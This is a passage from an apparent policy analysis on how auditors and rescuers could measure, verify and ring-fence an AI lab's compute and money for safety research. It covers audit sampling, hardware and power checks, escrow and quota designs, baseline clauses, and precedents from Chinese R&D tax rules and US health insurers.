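| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets; links to the jobs and AI agents it started, and to the agent that started it |
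| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | Model; tokens; transcript; whether the text feeds into training |
| Internal inference | An access key | Model; tokens; transcript; links to the AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The owner | Model; tokens; transcript; links to the workloads it monitors |

The lab would omit the transcript where it has agreed not to retain a user's text.

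In one of their sample entries, the user rlopez runs a job that takes 12,400 GPU-hours on GB200 chips. At 2.53 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 31,400 weighted GPU-hours. The lab then has to decide whether the job was capability research. The program's name, "evals.py", suggests that rlopez was testing a model, and the dataset's name, "rl-envs-v2", suggests environments for reinforcement learning. The job could count as safety research if researchers only used the environments to look for dangerous behaviour, but it was capability research if they also used them to train the next model. Someone has to read the code and follow the links to later jobs before adding the 31,400 hours to either total.

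Links between jobs matter because AI agents now launch much of this work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. People can't label that many agents' jobs by hand, so Dean and Larsen would combine classification by AI with manual checks. With these links, a reviewer could classify a project once and apply the label to everything its agents started. But if an agent on a safety project launched an experiment to make training cheaper, that experiment would be wrongly labeled as safety research. Reviewers would therefore need to check some of the final jobs in these chains as well as the original projects.

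The lab also has to estimate how much compute sat idle. Dean and Larsen include downtime, spare machines kept ready for breakdowns, and new racks not yet in use. In their example, 7 percent of compute is idle, almost twice the 4 percent that goes to non-capabilities research. A lab that wanted to hide a workload could report the chips running it as idle, so the auditor should check this number too.

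The lab would then publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with the method, the weights for each chip, the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. Dean and Larsen want the lab to face consequences if the figures are false. They would first put the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, then move them to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't lying. In a rescue, the loan agreement could create that liability from the start.

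### How the figure could be wrong

Even an honest lab may overstate its safety research, because that category is small and can be inflated by slight errors in classifying the much larger amount of capability research. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research takes 64 units of compute and non-capabilities research takes 4. If a classifier mislabels 2 percent of each, it moves 1.28 units of capability research into the smaller category and only 0.08 units the other way. The lab would then report 5.2 units of non-capabilities research instead of 4, an overstatement of 30 percent.

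A lab could also improve its figure by running a job without logging it, recording fewer GPU-hours than a job used, or running capability research under a customer account's access key. If the base is AI research compute, moving capability research into the customer category shrinks the base and raises the safety share. An auditor could look for this by comparing customer tokens with invoices, since a real customer normally pays. This check is especially useful where the lab has no transcripts.

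Dean and Larsen identify seven kinds of attack on their method. They single out two that could happen without anyone intending to deceive. The lab could use external compute that never enters the database, or it could misclassify capability research. For example, a manager might borrow a partner's cluster because it has free space, and nobody logs the hours. Or researchers might learn which project descriptions reviewers accept as safety research and start writing all their descriptions that way. Dean and Larsen recommend that each disclosure explicitly state that the company is doing neither, which means a manager who signs it has to find out whether that is true.

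They also list two risks that better reporting would not remove: executives might lie, and employees might conspire without the leadership's knowledge. Links between entries make a conspiracy harder to hide, because someone who invents a safety project also has to invent a plausible history of code, data and later jobs. But a lab with capable AI agents could produce that history with little effort.

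Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown in AI development, because a lab under such a restriction would have too much reason to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under significant pressure, but this figure is an estimate for a proposed system.

Anyone relying on the 6 percent error figure would have to specify what it is a percentage of. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a slowdown, capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of all compute. If the error could be 6 percentage points, a lab that reported 20 percent might be using 26, which is still a large cut. But if the safety floor were 5 percent of all compute, a lab that reported 5 percent might have done no safety research. If the error is instead 6 percent of the reported figure, that lab would have given safety research at least 4.7 percent.

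### Anthropic's week in July 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its compute allocation without an outside audit. They appear in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers the automation of AI research and the oversight of AI agents. The compute figures come from a single week, 13 to 20 July. About 6 percent of AI research compute went to safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The safety share was about 12 percent for research driven by AI agents.

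Anthropic called these estimates conservative. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* explains that the company counted compute as capability research when it advanced safety and capability equally. This is stricter than splitting such compute in half, but probably less strict than Dean and Larsen's rule, which counts work as capability research if it improves capability at all. Suppose that out of 100 units of research compute, 4 are purely for safety, 2 are mainly for safety but also improve capability, and 3 serve both aims equally. Splitting only the last 3 units would give a safety share of 7.5 percent. Anthropic's rule would give 6 percent if it counts all work that is mainly for safety as safety research, and Dean and Larsen's would give 4 percent.

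Some news reports misstated the 12 percent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported that AI-driven research made up 12 percent of Anthropic's AI research compute, which would measure automation rather than safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6 and 12 percent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". This changes both the purpose and the base, which was AI research compute and excluded compute used to serve customers. If research took about two-thirds of all compute, as Tom's Hardware's analysis of Anthropic's spending suggests, 6 percent of research compute would be about 4 percent of the total.

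The two correct figures also limit how much research compute the agents could have been using. Let a be the fraction of AI research compute that went to AI-driven research. The safety share of the remaining research compute was then

$$\frac{0.06 - 0.12a}{1-a}.$$

If agents drove a quarter of the research compute that week, the remaining research had a safety share of 4 percent. If they drove half, it had none. Some of the remaining work was surely safety research, so agents probably drove less than half. Anthropic's widely reported finding that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research doesn't give the agents' share, because it measures work rather than compute, and covers August rather than July.

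An estimate from a single week shows roughly how much compute a lab gives to safety research, and that the lab can produce such a figure. Even if Anthropic's figure was a third too low and the real share was 9 percent, a floor of 20 percent would require it to more than double its safety compute. Because the estimate predates any binding floor, it could later help reveal a sudden relabelling of other work as safety research.

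One week cannot show a trend, however, and the safety share can change even if safety research doesn't. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of research compute in a normal week, including 6 for safety. A large training run then ends early and leaves 30 units idle. If the base includes only compute in use, the same 6 units rise from 6 percent of the base to 8.6 percent. A contract should therefore require continuous logs and state whether idle chips belong in the base.

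The figure is also hard to compare with other labs'. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledged that labs have no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. It also warned that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. A lab with a 3 percent share could have a larger safety team than one with a 6 percent share.

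Anthropic has said that embedded evaluators from several organisations will monitor key metrics like these, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company describing compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That claim is easier to defend for total compute than for the share used for safety.

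### Checks that do not depend on the log

An auditor who starts from the lab's log can't find what the lab left out of it. To check that the total is complete, the auditor needs evidence from the chips, the buildings or the companies that bill the lab. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that outsiders can measure compute by examining operations per second, memory or the connections between devices, and that the amount and allocation of compute can be verified today or in the near future.

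An inventory of chips gives an upper limit on the compute a lab could have used. Suppose a lab has 50,000 identical chips, which can provide 109.2 million GPU-hours in a 91-day quarter. The lab uses 100 million but logs only 90 million and reports the other 19.2 million as idle. Its reported idle rate is then 17.6 percent, more than twice the true rate of 8.4 percent. An auditor can ask why so many expensive chips were idle, but a lab that has just lost customers may have a believable answer.

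Electricity records help test that answer, because a working chip draws much more power than an idle one. If a working chip and its share of the cooling draw 1 kilowatt, and an idle one draws 0.3, the lab's log implies it used 95.8 gigawatt-hours in the quarter. The meter would show 102.8, about 7 percent more. This is only a rough test, since power use varies between workloads and with the weather. The auditor would first have to measure how much power some known jobs use. Even then, a lab that hid 1 percent of its compute instead of 10 would probably escape notice.

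Cloud providers' records are better evidence for rented chips, because the provider keeps them for billing and has no reason to understate how much it sold. But each provider's records cover only its own machines. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so other companies hold a lot of compute that a lab might rent or borrow. An auditor can check the lab's bank records for payments to these companies. This should be easier in a rescue, when the rescuer already wants to know where the money goes, but it won't show compute that a partner provides for free.

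A lab could also split one large workload into many small ones. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, studied this tactic as a way to avoid rules that apply to large workloads. They derived a way to detect it under what they consider realistic assumptions about cloud providers' capabilities. Splitting helps a lab less under a safety share, because the GPU-hours still add up to the same total. But it could help if auditors ignore small projects, as Westover and Sheffield suggest they can. Auditors should therefore add up all the jobs in a project before deciding it is too small to examine.

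Some methods aim to determine whether chips are training a model or only running one. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* discusses letting chip owners run a list of approved models. It is hard to make sure they don't secretly train a stronger model at the same time. Even genuine inference may contribute to training, because a lab can use one model's answers to train another. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and is then trained on the results. Dean and Larsen classify these attempts as internal inference, so their log has to link inference to the research it supports.

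*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines a more demanding system for parties that don't trust each other. Devices called network taps capture data travelling between the lab's servers. The data goes to an evaluation environment that both sides rely on, where the verifier can repeat some of the computation and compare the results. The results should differ if the lab ran a different model from the one it claimed. The environment then produces a disclosure in a format both sides agreed on beforehand, without revealing the lab's other secrets. Repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring would protect the system against tampering.

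Such systems could be important between governments. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. A rescuer has an easier task, because it can demand access to the lab's buildings, accounts and staff in return for money. It should start with inventories, bills and logs. Tapping every important network link would take a failing lab time and money, so it makes sense mainly if the cheaper records don't match.

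A perfect system of taps could confirm the chips, hours, program and data used in rlopez's job, and perhaps show that a later training run used the same environments. It still could not show whether rlopez built them to study dangerous behaviour or to improve the next product. To find that out, a reviewer would need the project's plans and messages, and might have to interview the researcher.

### When a reported 20 percent is really 16.2 percent

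Missing compute and wrong labels both inflate the safety share, and their effects multiply. Let u be the fraction of all compute that is missing from the log, and m the fraction of claimed safety compute that the lab has misclassified. If the missing compute contains no safety research, and the lab has not mislabelled any safety research as capability research, then

$$s_{\text{true}} = s_{\text{reported}} \times (1-u) \times (1-m).$$

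Suppose the base for the lab with 50,000 chips is all compute in use. The lab logs 90 million of the 100 million GPU-hours it used and reports a safety share of 20 percent, or 18 million hours. A tenth of those hours actually went to capability research, so the true safety share is 16.2 million hours, or 16.2 percent of all the hours used. With the same error rates, the lab would have to report 24.7 percent to give safety research a true 20 percent.

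The table below shows the true share for a lab that reports 20 percent.

| Compute missing from the log | No safety work misclassified | 10% misclassified | 25% misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% | 18% | 16.2% | 13.5% |
| 20% | 16% | 14.4% | 12% |

An auditor could estimate by sampling how much of the claimed safety compute is misclassified. The lab divides the 18 million GPU-hours it claims for safety research into 18,000 blocks of 1,000, and the auditor draws 400 blocks at random. Because the blocks are the same size, each draw is ten times as likely to come from a project that used ten times as much compute, and the lab can't change those odds by splitting the project into smaller ones. Reviewers then examine the code, data and plans behind each sampled block.

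If a tenth of the claimed safety compute is misclassified, the auditor should find about 40 misclassified blocks. The number would fall between roughly 28 and 52 in 95 percent of such samples. If the auditor finds exactly 40, the estimated error rate is 10 percent, plus or minus 3 points, and the corrected safety share is between 17.4 and 18.6 percent.

That range doesn't include the true share of 16.2 percent because the auditor drew every block from the log, which omits 10 million hours. A larger sample of 4,000 blocks would narrow the range to between about 17.8 and 18.2 percent, which still excludes the true share.

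A sample of 400 blocks is likely, though, to include some bad labels even if they are rare. If 1 percent of the claimed compute were misclassified, the auditor would have a 98 percent chance of drawing at least one wrong block, but reviewers would have to recognise it. If 40 of the sampled blocks were wrong and the lab's descriptions fooled reviewers half the time, they would find about 20 and estimate a safety share of 19 percent.

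A mistake about one large project could distort the estimated error rate even more. If a single project supplied a fifth of the claimed safety compute, about 80 of the 400 blocks would come from it. The reviewers would probably judge all 80 the same way, so a wrong decision would move their estimate by 20 percentage points. A second group that doesn't know the first group's decisions should therefore review the largest projects again.

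The lab must also be unable to edit the log after it learns which blocks the auditor has chosen. Each day, it could give the auditor a cryptographic hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor would not need to see the log that day, but could check later that it still produces the same code.

To find the missing hours, the auditor needs a sample that starts from the chips. The auditor picks 400 random hours when a chip in the inventory was working, according to power or network records, and looks for each hour in the log. If a tenth of the compute were unlogged, about 40 of those hours would have no entry. If the error rate were exactly 10 percent in both samples, the corrected share would be 16.2 percent, with a range of about 15.5 to 16.9 percent.

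This works only for chips that the auditor knows about. If the lab ran the missing 10 million hours on a cluster borrowed from a partner, every working chip in the lab's own inventory would match an entry in the log, and the auditor would again conclude that the safety share was about 18 percent. The auditor would be most likely to find the cluster through a payment to the partner, the partner's records or an employee willing to report it.

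## How can a safety budget be ring-fenced?

Logs and samples show how a lab has already used its compute. A ring-fence is a rule or account that reserves money or compute for one purpose in advance. A rescuer can choose among several types of ring-fence, which prove different things.

### Reserving money

The simplest method is a separate bank account. The rescuer pays in $500 million for safety research, and the bank's statements show every payment and who received it. They don't show what work the money paid for, because a researcher's salary looks the same whether she spent the month studying deception or speeding up training. If the lab's finance department has sole control of the account, it can borrow the money when the lab is short of cash.

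With an escrow account, an independent agent holds the money and releases it only when a condition is met, such as an auditor certifying that safety researchers got their chips last quarter. Until then, the lab can't spend the money on anything else. Escrow also suits a rescue, because the lab may still fail. If it does, its other creditors could claim the balance of an ordinary account, but they usually couldn't claim escrowed money that the lab hadn't yet earned.

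Charities often ring-fence money with a restricted fund. A gift for a new library goes into the general bank account, but the charity keeps a running balance of the money it may spend only on the library. A lab could use such a fund to prove that charges against its safety budget add up, but someone would still have to check that each charge was for safety research.

A separate legal entity, such as a subsidiary for safety research, has its own staff, contracts, board and accounts, so an auditor can confirm everything it spent. However, it would probably rent the parent's chips at a price the parent sets, which could inflate its recorded spending. If the parent charges $30 million for compute that cost it $12 million, the parent keeps the $18 million difference, but the subsidiary's accounts still record $30 million of safety spending. The subsidiary's researchers might also lose access to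 unreleased models.

A cost centre is an accounting code that collects the costs of one unit or purpose. It doesn't set money aside, but it can give the most complete record of spending because it includes the lab's own money as well as the rescuer's. An outside auditor can give an opinion on a statement for that cost centre alone. The opinion would establish that the costs were real and that the lab followed its stated method of assigning them. The auditor would check whether the work was safety research only if the contract made its definition of safety research part of the audit.

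### Reserving compute

A dedicated cluster works like a separate bank account. The lab sets aside particular machines, only safety researchers can log in, and an inspector can count the chips. This proves how much capacity was available, but that capacity is fixed while the team's needs vary. Suppose a safety team has 5,000 chips and needs 2,000, 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 in four successive weeks. Its average need is 5,000, but 3,000 chips sit idle in each of the first two weeks, and it is short by 1,000 in the third and 5,000 in the fourth. It gets 14,000 of the 20,000 chip-weeks it needed. The cluster also ages, and the team may be left with machines that don't suit its work. As Gan notes, Anthropic's prospectus warns of the same risk for the company's own dedicated infrastructure.

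A reserved quota gives the team an amount of compute from the shared pool instead of particular machines. A quota of 20,000 chip-weeks every four weeks would cover the team's uneven demand, provided that other teams gave up chips in its busy weeks. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, would record both the team's entitlement and what it received. The contract has to specify what happens to unused compute. If it expires, managers gain by making the quota hard to use. Letting it accumulate without limit, however, means the lab can owe the team more and more compute without ever providing it.

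Under a priority rule, safety jobs go to the front of the queue, but the lab reserves no particular amount of compute for them. The scheduler's records can prove that safety research did not wait behind a product launch, but not that the lab did much of it, since a lab with few safety researchers will have few such jobs. Whichever method the rescuer chooses, it should ask for a record of how long jobs waited and which requests managers refused.

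A reservation should also not depend on chips that the lab can easily give up. In the contracts that Tom's Hardware lists, Anthropic owes Google minimum payments until July 2033. But either side can end Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in early 2027. A lab in trouble would probably cancel its most flexible contract first, ending any safety quota tied to those chips.

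### Why a ring-fence can add nothing

If a lab already spends $600 million a year on safety research and its rescuer puts $500 million in escrow for the same purpose, the lab can pay its existing safety staff from escrow and move $500 million of its own money to capability research. An auditor would find nothing wrong, because every payment from escrow is for genuine safety work, but total safety spending would still be $600 million.

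Let N be what the lab would have spent on safety anyway, and R the reserved amount. A lab that wants to spend no more on safety than it must will raise its spending by

$$\max(0,\; R - N).$$

If safety research would receive $600 million anyway, a reserve of $500 million adds nothing, and a reserve of $800 million adds only $200 million. Similarly, a compute quota of 5 units changes nothing for a team that already uses 5.

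N is what the lab would have spent on safety research without a rescue, which may differ from what it spent last year. A lab near insolvency that spent $600 million last year might have cut that to $200 million. The $500 million reserve then adds $300 million, even though total safety spending falls by $100 million. So a rescuer can't judge additionality just by checking whether spending went up.

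### Baseline clauses

A baseline clause replaces the unobservable N with a figure that accountants can check, usually what the firm spent in an earlier period. The lab in the example would have to keep spending $600 million of its own and add the rescuer's $500 million, for a total of $1.1 billion. Two such clauses have long been part of American grant law, both in the Elementary and Secondary Education Act, which pays for extra teaching in schools with many poor pupils.

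The "maintenance of effort" rule requires a school district to show that its state and local spending on education in the preceding year was at least 90 percent of the figure for the year before that, either in total or per pupil. A district that falls short, and has also failed the test at least once in the previous five years, loses part of its federal grant in proportion to the shortfall. The federal government can waive the test after a natural disaster or a steep fall in the district's revenue.

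This test is easy to apply, because it needs only two figures from ordinary accounts, but it is lenient. A lab could cut its own safety spending from $600 million to $540 million, $486 million and $437 million in three successive years and pass every time. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, the federal law on special education, is stricter. A school district must generally spend at least as much as it did the year before, with exceptions such as the departure of highly paid staff. If it falls short, the next year's test uses the amount it should have spent, not the amount it did spend.

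Even the stricter version protects only the old level of spending. Reuters reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure tripled between 2024 and 2025. If a lab's whole budget grew that fast and its safety spending stayed at the baseline, safety's share would fall by two-thirds in a year. A baseline clause therefore works best alongside a required share, because the amount the lab must spend on safety then rises with its budget.

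The baseline must also be narrow. The education test covers all of a district's school spending, so a district can pass it while moving its own money away from its poorest schools. A lab could likewise move money from safety to capability research if the baseline covered all its research.

A second rule, "supplement, not supplant", says that federal money may add to what a school would otherwise have received but may not replace it. For many years, auditors presumed a violation if a district used federal money for something the law already required, something it had paid for itself the year before, or something it provided to other pupils at its own expense. The district could rebut the presumption, for example with budget records showing that it would have cut the programme without the federal money.

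The lab in the example would fail this test, because the rescuer's money pays staff the lab itself paid the year before. The lab also couldn't use the money for tests that a safety law already requires. A lab that failed the test would probably reply that it had been about to dismiss the staff. The rescuer should believe this only if board papers or budgets from before the rescue talks support it.

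Congress replaced the cost-by-cost test for these education grants in 2015. Districts must now show that their method of distributing state and local money gives each school what it would have received without the federal grant. A lab could meet a similar test if it allocated compute by a written formula, such as a number of chips per researcher, and applied that formula to safety teams as though the rescuer's money did not exist. If executives decide case by case, as OpenAI's executives did with requests for extra compute, an auditor has no formula to examine.

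A lab that expects a rescue could cut safety research for a few months to lower its baseline, so the baseline period should begin well before the rescue talks. The definition of safety research must also stay the same after the baseline period, or the lab could report an increase by starting to count its security staff. Safety spending can also rise for reasons unrelated to the rescue. For example, Anthropic would expect its published measurements, which include compute allocation, to shift if labs coordinated on slowing frontier development. In that case, a rescuer might pay for an increase in safety research that would have happened anyway.

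### Which costs count as safety spending

A lab has to calculate what its safety research costs before anyone can compare that spending with a baseline. Direct costs, which come from safety research alone, include a full-time interpretability researcher's pay, the chips used in an experiment and an outside evaluator's invoice. Shared costs are for things that support several activities, such as offices, data engineers and building security.

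A lab divides shared costs using an allocation key, such as headcount or compute use, and the choice can greatly change reported safety spending. If safety researchers make up 15 percent of the research staff and use 6 percent of research compute, $200 million of shared costs adds $30 million to safety spending when divided by headcount but $12 million when divided by compute. The contract should fix a key for each type of cost, since headcount suits offices and compute suits data centres. A cruder solution, found in federal grant rules, is to let an organisation without a negotiated overhead rate claim a flat 15 percent of most direct costs.

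The cost of training the model that safety researchers study could distort the figures far more than office rent. If the model cost $1 billion to train and safety experiments made up a tenth of its internal use, allocating the training cost by use would add $100 million to safety spending, even though the lab trained the model to sell it. The safety budget should include only the extra cost of the experiments.

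Many researchers divide their time between safety and other work. Federal grant rules require salary charges to reflect the work people did, so a budget estimate made beforehand is not enough. A lab could have staff record their time by project each week. Because timesheets are easy to falsify, an auditor should compare them with job logs and changes to code. A researcher who reported four days a week on safety but ran only product experiments would need to explain the difference.

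Pay in shares complicates the calculation. Sacra, an investor-research site, notes that Anthropic's adjusted results exclude stock-based compensation. A researcher who earns $500,000 in cash and $2 million in shares costs five times as much if the shares are included, and shares in a failing lab may become worthless. A ring-fence for cash should therefore count only cash pay. Sacra also reports about $2 billion of donation-matching charges in the third quarter of 2026. If a contract counts gifts to safety nonprofits, it should exclude any matching payments the lab had promised before the rescue.

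### The price of an internal GPU-hour

A lab can also change its reported safety spending by changing what it charges its own researchers for compute. Ten million GPU-hours come to $12 million at an internal cost of $1.20 an hour, or $30 million at a market price of $3. A lab required to spend $30 million on safety compute could therefore provide 10 million hours if it charged the market price, but would have to provide 25 million if it charged its internal cost.

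A high compute price can make compliance harder for the lab if the contract requires a share of spending instead of a fixed sum. Suppose safety research uses 10 million of the lab's 200 million research GPU-hours and $40 million of its $300 million research payroll. At $1.20 per GPU-hour, safety research accounts for $52 million of $540 million in research spending, or 9.6 percent. At $3, it accounts for $70 million of $900 million, or 7.8 percent. Its share falls when compute becomes more expensive because safety research relies more on people than the lab's other research does. If the lab could choose the price, it would choose whichever one made compliance easier.

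The sales a lab gives up can be worth more than either price. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers, or about $6.80 of revenue per dollar spent. At that ratio, 10 million hours costing $12 million to provide could bring in about $82 million. This estimate assumes the lab could sell the extra hours on the same terms, but it helps explain why executives at a growing lab might refuse a safety team's request.

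A failing lab might pay almost nothing extra to use its idle chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites an earlier Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80 percent of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A lab with such contracts could lose its customers, assign the idle chips to safety research and report a large increase in safety spending without paying its suppliers anything extra. The researchers would still benefit from the chips, but a rescuer would be wrong to count the reported increase as new money.

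A lab could also inflate its reported safety spending by charging expensive short-term compute rentals to safety research. Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter of 2026 at $9.86 billion, and reports that the company blamed a fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. If that compute cost twice as much per hour as the rest, the average price would be about a third above the long-term price.

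A contract can prevent most of this by requiring one average price for each type of chip, whoever uses it. An auditor can then multiply the hours used on each type by its price, add up the results, and compare the total with the compute expense in the accounts. If the lab charged safety research $3 an hour for chips that cost $1.20 on average, either the total would exceed the expense in the accounts or another team's price would be suspiciously low.

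### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

Anthropic's prospectus (S-1), filed on 26 October 2026, shows how far a large lab's ordinary accounts could support these checks. Anthropic reports its total spending on compute, but this spending is spread across three broader cost categories, none of which is labelled as safety. Cost of revenue covers running Claude for paying customers, research and development covers training, research and internal use, and sales and marketing includes fees to companies that resell the models.

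| First half of 2026 | Amount | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $8.95 billion | Prospectus |
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | Prospectus |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Safety research | No figure | None |

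American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense but not to break it down by purpose, so the absence of a safety figure doesn't show that Anthropic spends little on safety. Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* reports that an earlier draft described the returns on Anthropic's safety investments as unclear, and the only figure it could offer alongside that statement was the company's own 6 percent estimate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi argues that the filing plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, which might be deliberate in a document written for investors.

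Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the 6 percent comes from Anthropic's voluntary measurements, which the company plans to publish regularly. If the measured week in July was typical, Anthropic would have spent about $356 million on safety compute in six months, which is 6 percent of $5.93 billion. This is a rough guess, partly because the $5.93 billion also includes internal use unrelated to AI research, and an investor could not check it against any line in the accounts.

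Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Suppliers bill the company for chips regardless of what it runs on them, and Anthropic divides the cost among its activities by a method it does not disclose. An auditor can check the total against invoices and bank payments, but needs internal logs to check how Anthropic divided it.

At a lab that pools its chips, a restricted account for buying them would prove very little, because the lab can use the chips for capability research once they join the pool. The ring-fence has to apply to how the lab uses the chips, through a quota or priority rule in the scheduler. The restricted account can pay for salaries and outside research.

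The pool also mixes chip types. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and researchers often have to adapt code written for one type before it runs well on another. A safety team whose quota moved to an unfamiliar chip could lose weeks of work even if its weighted GPU-hours stayed the same. The quota should therefore specify chip types, or the team should get notice and engineering help before a move.

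Anthropic also has far more cash than a lab in need of rescue would. At the end of June 2026 it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a $500 million safety reserve would have been less than half a percent of that. The strongest reason to keep such a reserve in escrow is that it might be the only money left at a lab about to miss payroll.

A rescuer could require the lab to add a separate note to its accounts, rather than accept the categories in a prospectus. The note would list safety salaries, outside payments, GPU-hours by chip type and the price per hour. The lab would use the contract's definition of safety research, restate the baseline year in the same form, and reconcile every figure with its totals for research and compute.

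## What happened when other firms had to spend a set share?

Several governments have required or rewarded a minimum level of spending on a chosen purpose, and economists and public auditors have measured how firms responded. China targeted research, the United States targeted medical care, and India targeted social causes. The British government negotiated commitments with individual companies, including two banks that needed rescuing in 2009 and the buyer of an engineering group in 2018.

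### Relabelled research in China

China's InnoCom programme cut the income tax rate to 15 percent for firms it certified as high-tech. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum fraction of its sales on research and development (R&D). Before 2008, the threshold was 5 percent for every firm, and the ordinary tax rate for domestic firms was 33 percent. A reform in 2008 lowered the ordinary rate to 25 percent and made the threshold depend on annual sales. The new threshold was 6 percent for firms with sales below 50 million yuan (about $7.75 million), 4 percent for those between 50 and 200 million, and 3 percent for larger firms.

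The lower rate applied to all of a firm's taxable profit as soon as the firm qualified. A firm with sales of 300 million yuan, profits of 30 million and R&D spending at 2.9 percent of sales could cut its tax bill by about 3 million yuan if it spent another 300,000 on research, or appeared to.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Only 8 percent of the records showed any R&D. Unusually many of the firms that reported R&D were at or just above the threshold for their own size, with no such cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms, which already paid low taxes before 2008, did not cluster at the old 5 percent threshold, but they did cluster at 3 percent once the reform removed their tax privileges.

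To qualify for the programme, firms had to apply and undergo a special audit, and after 2008 the finance ministry and the national tax bureau joined the science ministry in certifying them. Inventing a purchase was risky because the tax authority also held invoice records from a firm's business partners, but relabelling a genuine expense was easier. Chinese accounting standards include R&D in administrative expenses, along with office salaries, travel and equipment, so a firm could report an office manager's pay as research without changing its total costs.

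Chen and colleagues looked for this by subtracting R&D from administrative expenses and comparing the remainder with sales. The remainder fell abruptly at each threshold. Among large firms, the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, or about 26 percent of the R&D they needed to qualify. The drop was 1.3 percent of sales among medium firms and 1.4 percent among small firms. The researchers found no sign that firms had manipulated their sales or other costs.

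The drop is strong evidence of relabelling but doesn't measure it exactly. Firms chose whether to enter the programme, so those above the threshold differed from those below in other ways. Some may also have cut administrative spending to pay for research, or started recording research they had previously overlooked. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model of how firms decide between doing research and relabelling, and fitted it to the large firms. They estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported R&D on average, ranging from 4.3 percent for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent for one at the ninetieth.

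Relabelling was probably a much larger part of the *increase* in reported R&D. Suppose a large firm reports R&D of exactly 3 percent of sales, and 24.2 percent of that is relabelled. Its real R&D is then 2.27 percent of sales. In the model, the median participating firm raised its real R&D by 16.4 percent, so this firm would have spent about 1.95 percent without the programme. Its reported R&D has risen by 1.05 percentage points, and about 0.73 of those points, or 70 percent, are relabelled costs. This illustration is rough because it combines an average with a median. But even if a rescuer found that three-quarters of a lab's reported safety research was genuine, most of the increase it had paid for could still be relabelled costs.

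An auditor could apply the Chinese test to a single lab by watching spending in the categories closest to safety research. If safety spending rises by $50 million in the quarter when the floor takes effect, and spending on information security and general model testing falls by about the same amount, the lab has probably moved existing costs into the safety category. The auditor should expect this even at a lab that does a lot of real safety work, because in the model a small overstatement cost firms little, though the cost rose steeply as the relabelled fraction grew.

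Chen and colleagues also compared the threshold with an ordinary tax credit that rewards every yuan of R&D. They found that a threshold can buy more real research where relabelling is common, because officials have fewer firms to inspect. A rescuer has only one firm to inspect, which should make relabelling even harder.

### Costlier care at American health insurers

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires American health insurers to spend a minimum share of their premiums on care. The measure is the medical loss ratio, which Kirchhoff (2014), in *Medical Loss Ratio Requirements Under the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, describes as the share of premium dollars that goes to medical benefits instead of overhead or profit. In simplified form, the federal regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces defines it as

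$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{medical claims} + \text{spending on quality improvement}}{\text{premiums} - \text{certain taxes and fees}}.$$

The minimum is generally 80 percent for insurance sold to individuals and small employers and 85 percent for large employers. Insurers use a three-year average, and those with few customers get some leeway because a handful of expensive patients can change their ratio. An insurer that falls short must pay its customers a rebate. Rebates totaled $957.6 million for 2023 and $1.64 billion for 2024, when they benefited 8.6 million people, according to Mark Farrah Associates' *A Brief Summary of the 2024 Health Insurance Medical Loss Ratio* (2026).

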